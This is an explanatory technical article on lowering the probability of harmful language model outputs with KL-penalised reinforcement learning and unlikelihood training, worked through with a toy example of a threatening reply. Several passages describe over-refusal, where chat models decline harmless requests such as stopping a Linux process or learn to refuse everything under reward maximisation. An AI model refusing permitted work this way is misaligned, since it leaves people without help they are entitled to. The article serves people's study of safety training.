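# Suppressing harmful language model outputs with KL-penalised reinforcement learning and unlikelihood training

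## Language models, harmful outputs and the two training methods

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Its training text comes largely from the web, so it assigns some probability to insults, instructions for crimes and other outputs that developers do not want. Suppression means lowering the probability that a model produces a specified kind of output, and two families of training methods do this. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rewards acceptable outputs and reduces the reward as the model drifts from its original state. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of particular bad texts. Both methods leave some chance of a harmful output, called the residual probability, and both can change how the model answers requests unrelated to harm.

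### How a model assigns probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a positive or negative number, called a logit, for each token on the list. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software then uses the probabilities to draw a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws the token that marks the end.

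Suppose that training lowers the third logit from 0 to −2. The third token's probability drops to 0.01. The other two rise to 0.72 and 0.27, although their logits have not changed, because the probabilities must sum to one. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a token suppressed by training keeps some probability. Sampling settings also change the probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) divided the logits by a "temperature" of 0.7 in some of their experiments. Dividing the original three logits by 0.7 cuts the least likely token's probability from 0.09 to 0.04 without any training.

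The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.00003. Because these products get so small, practitioners add logarithms instead of multiplying. A prompt usually has an enormous number of differently worded harmful replies, each with a small probability, so developers care about the sum of their probabilities.

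In a toy example, an angry user asks for help with a message to a colleague, and the model has four possible replies: a refusal (probability 0.60), a common safe answer that drafts a calm email (0.25), a rarer safe answer that suggests talking in person (0.10), and a harmful answer that drafts a threat (0.05). Each reply can stand for a group of similar texts. The 5 percent for the harmful answer is on the high side, since *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports harmful replies at rates between 1.5 and 3.1 percent for four Qwen and Llama models.

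Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model toward a narrower aim. It adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers from which the network computes its logits. A developer therefore cannot edit the four probabilities above directly. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes the threat less likely here also changes the logits for other prompts. To track these side effects, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before suppression, called the reference model.

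### Deciding which outputs are harmful

Neither method defines harm, so in practice an output counts as harmful if it has been labelled that way. The label may come from a person, a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a model that estimates whether a text belongs to a category such as hate speech) or a reward model, and all of these sources make errors.

People disagree about what is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two annotators and a model judge labelled the same pairs of prompts and replies. One annotator marked 103 pairs as harmful, the other 161 and the judge 163. Labelling the prompts instead does not solve the problem, because whether a prompt draws a harmful reply can depend on the model. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 159 of those did so from exactly one.

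Word lists are easy to use but ignore context. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited two word lists, two toxicity classifiers and three guard models, which are classifiers that screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one list or toxicity classifier had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people, against 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The guard models showed a bias in the same direction, and the systems often missed private information and explicit hate speech. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of what the lists and toxicity classifiers flagged. That figure comes from 500 sentences that over-represent cases where the systems disagreed, so it is not an error rate for ordinary web text, but the lists and toxicity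 classifiers clearly flagged too much. Chat models can make the same mistake by declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls models from 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program.

Model judges can also err in the opposite direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 200 replies. The two agreed on 93 percent, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge passed a reply that people had marked unsafe. Such a judge will underestimate the harm rate, and a model trained against it will be rewarded for some harmful text. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are better at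 recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

A reward model learns from comparisons. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a person sees two replies to a prompt and picks one, and a language model with an extra output layer learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate that a person would prefer the first reply is

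1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If one reply scores 2 points higher than another, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that a person would prefer it. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it. The model therefore ranks replies but does not set a threshold between harmful and acceptable ones, so a developer who wants one must add it. The human comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the most positive of four continuations, two hired labellers picked the same one 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 62 percent of the time.

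### Measuring drift with KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same replies,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over replies y of P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose training moves 0.04 of probability from the harmful reply to the refusal.

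| Reply | Reference model | Trained model | Term with trained model as P | Term with reference model as P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.0413 | −0.0387 |
| Common safe answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarer safe answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.0161 | +0.0805 |
| Divergence in nats | | | about 0.025 | about 0.042 |

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model depends on which comes first. KL(trained ‖ reference) is called reverse KL, and KL(reference ‖ trained) is called forward KL. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is nearly always reverse KL.

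Reverse KL is convenient for suppression because it weights each logarithm by the trained model's probability, so a reply that the trained model has stopped producing adds almost nothing. Removing the threat completely and moving its probability of 0.05 to the refusal gives a reverse KL of 0.052 nats. Forward KL for the same change is infinite, because it contains the logarithm of 0.05 divided by zero. Reverse KL penalises the model more heavily for producing replies that the reference model rarely gave. Moving 0.05 onto a reply to which the reference model gave a probability of 0.0001 adds about 0.31 nats.

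### One formula for each method

Write π for the trained model, π₀ for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of reply y. KL-penalised reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise its average reward minus β times its reverse KL divergence from the reference model:

maximise (average of r(y) over replies drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Suppose each acceptable reply gets a reward of 1 and the threat gets 0. The reference model then scores 0.95, with no penalty. The trained model in the table scores 0.99 minus a penalty of 0.025β. With β at 0.1, that is about 0.987, so the change improves the score. With β at 2, it is about 0.94, which is worse than the reference model's score, though a smaller change could still be an improvement.

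Unlikelihood training adjusts the model to reduce a loss that rises with the probability p of an unwanted text:

minimise −α · log(1 − p).

When α is 1, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.051 at p = 0.05 and 0.010 at p = 0.01. Developers normally add this loss to an ordinary training loss on good text, and α sets its weight.

Reinforcement learning needs a scorer that can grade anything the model writes, while unlikelihood training needs examples of bad text but no scorer once someone has labelled them. The unlikelihood term depends only on p, the threat's probability, so it is the same whether the 0.04 removed from the threat goes to the refusal or to the rarer safe answer. Reverse KL also depends on where that probability goes, and is 0.025 nats if it goes to the refusal and 0.031 nats if it goes to the rarer answer.

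The reward alone would also not separate a model that always refused from one that kept both safe answers, because both would earn a perfect average of 1 in this example. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that maximising reward with no penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however few they are, even if the reward is perfectly correct. Always refusing has a reverse KL of 0.51 nats, and the penalty on this divergence protects the safe answers. The paper also shows that the penalised objective has an exact optimum, which is a reweighted version of the reference model.

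### Where the methods came from

Both methods were first developed for problems other than harmful text. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used KL-penalised reinforcement learning to improve the melodies written by a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The network's tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. They based the reward on rules of music theory, but did not trust the rules to capture what makes a tune good, and earlier reinforcement learning had tended to overwrite what a network had learned from data. So they kept a fixed copy of the network and penalised KL divergence from it. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing, and the same method raised the share of valid molecules from a network that generated chemical structures.

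Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to GPT-2 and replaced written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the model was fine-tuned using 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for vivid description. The sentiment task also covered harmful text, because labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. In one overnight run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but still held the model to natural language. The resulting model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the starting point, which shows that the same method can train a model towards harmful text as well as away from it. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty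 in 2026.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, tried to reduce repetition. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the correct next token, so they added a term that lowers the probability of tokens already in the preceding text. A second version penalises repeats in text the model itself has written, and fewer than 1,500 updates with this version reduced repetition substantially. The same loss can penalise any text that someone can mark as unwanted.

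### Why filtering does not replace training

Developers can also remove harmful text from the training data, or block harmful replies before users see them. Many do so and still train the model to avoid harmful outputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, followed by a separate round of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on safety data.

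Filtering the training data works best for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without documents related to biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to teach it, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is less suited to preventing a threat to a colleague, which takes only ordinary words and no rare knowledge. Removing every text that could teach a model to write such a threat would remove much fiction and journalism, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes evidence that harmful data in pretraining sometimes improves a system's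 safety and sometimes worsens it. Filtering also doesn't help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch.

Output filters miss some harmful text and block some safe text. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guard models at thresholds that flag at most 5 percent of safe items. The best catches 93.2 percent of harmful replies and the next best 65.7 percent. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 replies are threats. At those rates, the best filter would let through 3 or 4 threats and the runner-up 17, and either could block up to 48 of the 950 acceptable replies. Filtering is harder still when a live service screens each reply as it appears, because the filter must decide before the reply is complete. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests its filter that way and uses one decision rule throughout, having found that a separate threshold for each benchmark inflates the average score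 by about three points. If a model's weights are published, anyone who runs it can leave out the filter. They can also remove the model's trained suppression by fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer undo most existing safeguards of that kind.

Training is therefore useful because it lowers the number of harmful replies a filter has to catch. If training cuts the threats from 50 in 1,000 to 10, the best filter lets through fewer than one. This assumes that the filter misses the same share of threats after training, but it may miss a larger share. If a developer uses the same classifier as the reward and the output filter, training steers the model away from the threats that the classifier recognises. The ten that remain will tend to be ones it scores as safe, so the filter will catch few of them.

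## Specifying what the model should do once the harmful output is removed

Removing the threat in the running example frees 0.05 of probability, which must go to the other three replies. A training objective therefore has to specify how the safe replies split that probability as well as how far the threat's probability should fall. Average reward alone leaves the split undetermined, but adding a KL penalty determines it, and the resulting optimum has a short exact formula.

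### What reward alone leaves open

A model's average reward is the mean of its replies' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. It reaches its maximum only when every reply that scores below the best has a probability of zero. Suppose a reward model scores the refusal at 1.0, the calm email at 1.1, the suggestion to talk in person at 1.2 and the threat at 0. Only a model that always suggests talking in person achieves the maximum average of 1.2. Always suggesting it would still be optimal if it scored only 0.001 higher than the calm email.

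If the three safe replies all earn a reward of 1, always refusing is only one of infinitely many optimal mixtures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over these mixtures, so where training ends up depends on the path it takes. Korbak and colleagues argue that better exploration would not help, because the fault lies in the objective. Even if training sampled every possible text equally often, the optimum would be the same. They cite cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

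### Deriving the optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty, the quantity to maximise for a single prompt is

sum over y of π(y) · r(y) − β · sum over y of π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

subject to the probabilities π(y) summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that enforces the constraint. Add λ · (sum of π(y) − 1) to the objective, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

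r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c,

where c is the same for every reply. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) completes the argument:

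average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence between π and the fixed target distribution π*.

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Adding 10 to every reward multiplies every factor by the same amount, which Z cancels, so it doesn't matter that a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. The optimum depends on the rewards only through those differences divided by β, so doubling every reward changes it in the same way as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

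With the graded rewards above and β at 0.5, the optimal policy assigns a probability of 0.565 to the refusal, 0.288 to the calm email, 0.141 to talking in person and 0.006 to the threat. The small differences in reward shift the mixture a little, whereas maximising reward without the KL penalty would have eliminated two of the three safe replies.

### Reading the formula as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. This interpretation is most literal when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is acceptable. Suppose a classifier estimates that probability as 0.99 for each safe reply and 0.10 for the threat. Multiplying by the reference model's probabilities gives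 0.9405 for the safe replies together and 0.005 for the threat. After rescaling, the threat has a probability of 0.5 percent, which is the chance that a reply is the threat given that it is acceptable, by the classifier's estimate. Halving β squares the classifier's probabilities, as if a second, independent classifier had given the same estimates, and the threat's probability falls to 0.05 percent.

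Nobody observes the "evidence" here. In the 2022 paper, it is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, rewords this as the assumption that the model optimally trades off reward against fit to the prior. The Bayesian reading is an interpretation of the formula and gives no independent reason to think that the reward or the prior is right.

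Its practical use is to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A suppressed model can fail because the developer chose the wrong target or because training did not reach the right one, and these failures need different remedies. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL-penalised method works because it matches a target distribution. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target using forward KL and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

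*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward term in the same objective still pushes towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. This account and the Bayesian reading both fit the formula. With the graded rewards and β at 0.01, the optimum puts more than 99.9 percent of the probability on talking in person, so the penalty preserves variety only when β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little help in choosing β and does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF runs rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

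Some researchers who accept the mathematics object that a developer often wants only the best output. For example, someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze doesn't benefit from a model that spreads its answers over the ten shortest routes. They argue that a developer who wants variety should reward variety, and that staying close to web text is a crude substitute. The paper partly anticipates this objection in a footnote. It accepts that people may care only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but gives two reasons to keep the whole distribution. First, the spread of a model's answers measures its uncertainty, and this measure is often well calibrated in larger models. Second, the most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and compare them, for instance by taking the most common answer to a question, do better. The second reason only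 partly answers the objection, because the objectors want the highest-quality output, which may not be the most probable one.

The objection is weaker for suppression. A reward that only separates threats from everything else contains no information about which safe reply is best, so there is no single best output to converge on, and the reference model is the only guide to how often each safe reply should appear. If a reward does rank the safe replies, its ranking contains errors, and the reference model limits how far the optimal policy follows them.

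The quality of the prior is a more serious worry. All the protection comes from the reference model, which learned to predict text and assigns some probability to many bad outputs. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that a KL constraint to a purely predictive model does not reliably control an advanced agent. The formula shows how a reward error can make an unlikely bad output common. If a reply has a reference probability of 0.001, β is 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores the reply 0.69 points above all the others, the optimal policy produces it about half the time.

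### Removing the harmful output exactly

A developer might prefer to rule out the threat altogether while changing everything else as little as possible. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) calls this a minimal targeted update. It is the distribution with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference model among all those that give the unwanted outputs zero probability. The paper's method, Targeted Negative Training, trains the model directly towards this distribution.

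Let ε be the reference model's total probability of harmful replies. The solution, M, sets those replies to zero and rescales the rest:

M(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − ε) for acceptable replies, and 0 for harmful ones.

Dymetman gives a short proof that nothing else is closer. Take any distribution q that never produces a harmful reply. For every reply that q does produce, π₀(y) equals (1 − ε) · M(y). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

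KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ M) − log(1 − ε).

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q ‖ M) is zero only when q is M. So M is the closest such distribution to the original model, and its KL divergence from that model is −log(1 − ε) nats, which is roughly ε when ε is small.

In the running example, exact removal divides each safe output's probability by 0.95. This raises the probability of the refusal to 0.632, the common safe answer to 0.263 and the rarer one to 0.105. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.051 nats. It is slightly larger, 0.052 nats, if all the freed probability goes to the refusal, and 0.061 nats if it all goes to the rarer answer. Always refusing gives ten times the divergence of exact removal. At the harm rates of 1.5 to 3.1 percent in the Qwen and Llama models, exact removal would give a divergence between 0.015 and 0.031 nats.

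M is also the reference model conditioned on the reply being acceptable. Anyone with a perfect detector could sample from M without training, by drawing replies from the reference model until one is not a threat. In the example, this takes 1.05 draws per reply on average.

Korbak and colleagues illustrate exact removal with a dialogue system that must never curse. They multiply π₀(x) by an indicator b(x) and rescale, but they print its values the wrong way round, as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would leave only texts with curses. Their next sentence says that texts with curses have probability zero, so b(x) should be 1 for texts without a curse. Korbak's thesis repeats the error.

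### How much harm remains at a given β

The KL-penalised optimum approaches M as β shrinks. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove this for rewards of 1 and 0, in work on mathematical proofs where the unwanted outputs are incorrect answers. For the same rewards, the formula for π* gives the residual probability directly:

residual = ε / ( ε + (1 − ε) · e^(1/β) ).

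If the gap between the two rewards is Δ instead of 1, Δ/β replaces 1/β. The table applies this to the four replies.

| Reply | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Common safe answer | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Rarer safe answer | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Harmful answer | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.0000024 | 0 |
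| Reverse KL in nats | 0 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The residual probability is about 0.7 percent at β = 0.5 and 2.4 in a million at β = 0.1. At β = 2, the best compromise still produces a threat 3.1 percent of the time.

A finite gap in reward never removes an output completely. If the gap is Δ, the optimal policy divides the odds of a harmful reply by e^(Δ/β). For Δ = 1, this factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Because the factor is finite, the odds reach zero only if β shrinks to zero or the harmful reply has a reward of minus infinity.

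Because the formula works on odds, the residual also depends heavily on the prompt, and a value of β that looks low enough on typical prompts can be far too high for the worst ones. Suppose a user pastes in a half-written threat and asks the model to finish it, and the reference model complies 90 percent of the time. The optimal policy still complies 55 percent of the time at β = 0.5, but only about 4 times in 10,000 at β = 0.1.

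Dymetman suggests choosing the acceptable failure rate first and computing β from it. If ρ is the residual probability that the developer will accept, and the rewards are again 1 and 0, then

1/β = log( (1 − ρ)/ρ ) − log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

Reducing the rate of harmful outputs from 5 percent to 0.1 percent requires β ≈ 0.25, while reducing it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent requires β ≈ 0.43. The same β has different effects on different reference models, so copying a value from someone else's run is unsafe even if the rewards match. Calculating β requires an estimate of ε, which a developer can get by scoring a batch of the reference model's outputs.

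Safe replies with equal rewards keep their old proportions, so the refusal is 2.4 times as likely as the common safe answer in every column of the table. In the ideal result, the refusal's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.632 only because it receives its proportional share of the freed probability. If a suppressed model refuses far more often than that, the cause is the reward or the training procedure. Suppression also doesn't improve the safe replies, so a reference model that refused too often will still do so.

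This protection depends on the rewards being exactly equal. A difference of 0.1 in reward between two safe replies changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. With the graded rewards from earlier, lowering β to 0.1 takes the probability of the refusal from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of talking in person from 0.10 to 0.37. A low β suppresses the threat more strongly, but it also amplifies small and possibly meaningless differences in the reward model's scores for acceptable text.

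### Why real training costs more

The KL divergence of 0.051 nats holds if the developer can set each reply's probability separately for each prompt. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so it also alters replies to harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, where the ideal update would change almost nothing. These extra changes add to the 0.051 nats.

The target is also hard to reach within a single reply, because the model writes one token at a time. An email that opens "I need you to understand" can continue calmly or turn into a threat. To match M exactly, the model would have to adjust the probability of each next token, in every partial reply it might write, according to the chance that the reference model would finish with an acceptable reply if it continued from that token.

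Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple yes-or-no checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the target, and gives a small example with a deliberately limited model. In the example, a text is a sequence of three symbols and is valid if the first and last symbols are equal. The base model produces valid sequences about 35 percent of the time. The trained model can condition only on the immediately preceding symbol, so it generates the last symbol without access to the first. Among models with this limit, the one closest to the exact target in forward KL produces valid sequences only 39 percent of the time. Lowering β pushes validity close to 100 percent, but only because the model collapses onto a single sequence. A large language model can condition on all the preceding text, so it does not face this obstacle, but judging unfinished replies is still difficult.

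Labelling errors change the target distribution. Suppose the classifier misses a fifth of the threats, so that 0.01 of their 0.05 probability earns full reward. Removing everything it flags and rescaling the rest raises the missed threats from 1 percent to 1.04 percent of outputs. With β at 0.1 and perfect labels, the residual was 2.4 in a million, so the missed threats now account for nearly all of the remaining harm, and lowering β further cannot reduce them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own method could likewise make unflagged bad words more common.

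When the classifier wrongly flags safe replies, removing everything it flags moves the model further from the original. If it catches every real threat but also mistakes the suggestion to talk in person for one, exact removal deletes the suggestion along with the threats. The probability of the refusal rises to 0.706 and that of the calm email to 0.294, and the KL divergence from the original model more than triples, to 0.163 nats.

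## Running reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers cannot set reply probabilities directly, so KL-penalised reinforcement learning moves a model towards the optimal distribution through hundreds or thousands of small parameter updates. Each update uses on-policy data, meaning replies sampled from the model being trained. The formula for the optimum does not settle several practical choices, including how to estimate the KL divergence, and one common choice can leave the model producing far more harmful replies than the formula predicts.

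### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. If every prompt invites harm and the reward covers only safety, refusing always earns the highest reward, and the model may learn to refuse everything. Adding ordinary prompts with a reward for helpfulness means that a model that refuses everything earns less. The KL penalty measures drift only on the prompts in the batch, so ordinary prompts are also needed for it to cover answers to harmless requests, such as those for soup recipes. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) scored safety and helpfulness separately for the Qwen2.5 and Mistral models that they trained for safety.

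The model then writes several replies to each prompt. Comparing their scores shows which replies were better than usual, but only if the scores differ. If each reply has a 0.05 probability of containing a threat, a group of four replies contains at least one threat about 19 percent of the time, and a group of 16 about 56 percent. The model learns nothing about threats from the remaining groups, so very rare harmful outputs need other techniques.

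Next, the reward model, classifier or rule scores the replies. Lambert warns that replies cut off by a length limit get unpredictable scores, and recommends scoring only replies that reach their end marker and penalising the rest. This recommendation also matters for suppression, because a reply may be cut off before its harmful part.

If the reward combines safety with other aims, both β and the weight on safety need tuning. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes therapy chatbots trained on a score for clinical skill minus a weighted penalty for safety violations. With a weight of 0.1, the violation rate was 0.13, compared with 0.43 without the penalty. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable.

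### From scores to an update

The rest of the step turns scores into advantages, and advantages into a parameter update. A reply's advantage A(y) is its reward, after subtracting the KL term, minus a baseline that estimates what the model usually earns on that prompt. The policy-gradient formula is

gradient of the average reward = average over sampled replies y of A(y) · ∇ log π(y).

Here ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply reduces noise without changing the average update.

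Suppose training has already lowered the threat's probability from 0.05 to 0.01 and raised the refusal's from 0.60 to 0.64. The model samples two refusals, one calm email and one threat, "Watch your back". The judge scores the threat 0 and the other replies 1. For each token, the KL term is β, here 0.1, times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's.

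| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio | Reward after subtracting the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.10 | 0.025 | −1.386 | +0.139 |
| your | 0.625 | 0.50 | −0.223 | +0.022 |
| back | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole reply | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.609 | +0.161 |

The threat is now rarer than in the reference model, so its log ratio is negative, and subtracting the penalty raises its reward from 0 to 0.161. Each refusal gets 1 − 0.1 · log(0.64/0.60), or 0.994, and the email gets 1. Those three replies average 0.996, so the threat's advantage is −0.835. The same calculation gives each refusal an advantage of +0.275 and the email +0.284.

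Suppose we update on the threat alone, applying a step size of 0.1 directly to the logits. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, which is 0.975 for "Watch". The update lowers that logit by 0.081 and the token's probability from 0.025 to roughly 0.023. A real update changes shared parameters instead of the logits directly, so it also affects other prompts.

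As the threat becomes rarer, the KL term adds more to the threat's reward. Training converges when every reply has the same penalised reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Setting r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equal to a constant recovers the formula for π*.

### How the algorithms differ

The calculation above is leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt as its baseline. Plain REINFORCE uses a simpler baseline, such as the average over the batch. RLOO adds up the KL terms across a reply and gives all its tokens the same advantage, so "Watch", "your" and "back" each get −0.835.

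Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gives each token its own advantage. It trains a value network, a further copy of the language model that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. If the predicted reward drops sharply after "Watch", most of the negative advantage falls on that token. PPO also takes several update steps on each batch, typically up to four, and limits their effect. With ρ as a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, PPO maximises the average of

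min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, the threat stops pushing "Watch" down once the token's probability falls from 0.025 to below 0.020. This does not replace the KL penalty, because the comparison is with the model that generated the batch and not with the reference model. Twenty-one batches that each remove a fifth of a token's probability leave less than 1 percent of it.

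Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, keeps the clip but saves memory by dropping the value network. It calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four replies get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the 0 is for a threat, the threat's advantage is −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. In a group of 16, a single threat has an advantage of −3.87, but if half the replies are threats, each has an advantage of −1. GRPO usually adds the KL term to the loss separately.

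Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose replies mostly earn the same reward. In suppression, these include prompts on which the model is rarely harmful, so the division strengthens the signal from a rare threat and, equally, from a judge's occasional false alarm. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division, as do Sabbaghi and colleagues. Without it, the advantages match RLOO's up to a constant factor when the rewards are the same.

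### Three estimators of the KL term

There are too many possible replies to compute the KL divergence between whole replies exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. Let R be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. The usual estimators are

k1 = −log R

k2 = ½ · (log R)²

k3 = R − 1 − log R.

The table applies them to the running example, treating each reply as one token.

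| Reply | Trained model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Common safe answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarer safe answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.025 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true divergence of 0.025 nats, while k2 does not. Developers often prefer k3 because it usually varies less between samples. In this example it varies more, because R is large for a reply that training has suppressed.

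An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimator's value for each reply and how often the model samples that reply, so the gradient of the average has two parts:

average of ∇k + average of k · ∇ log π.

A KL term in the reward contributes only k · ∇ log π to the gradient, because the software treats rewards as fixed numbers. A KL term in the loss contributes only ∇k, because the software cannot differentiate through the random choice of tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for the k1 and k3 estimators and tests each one in the reward and in the loss.

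| KL term | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Matches forward KL for each token | Stable |

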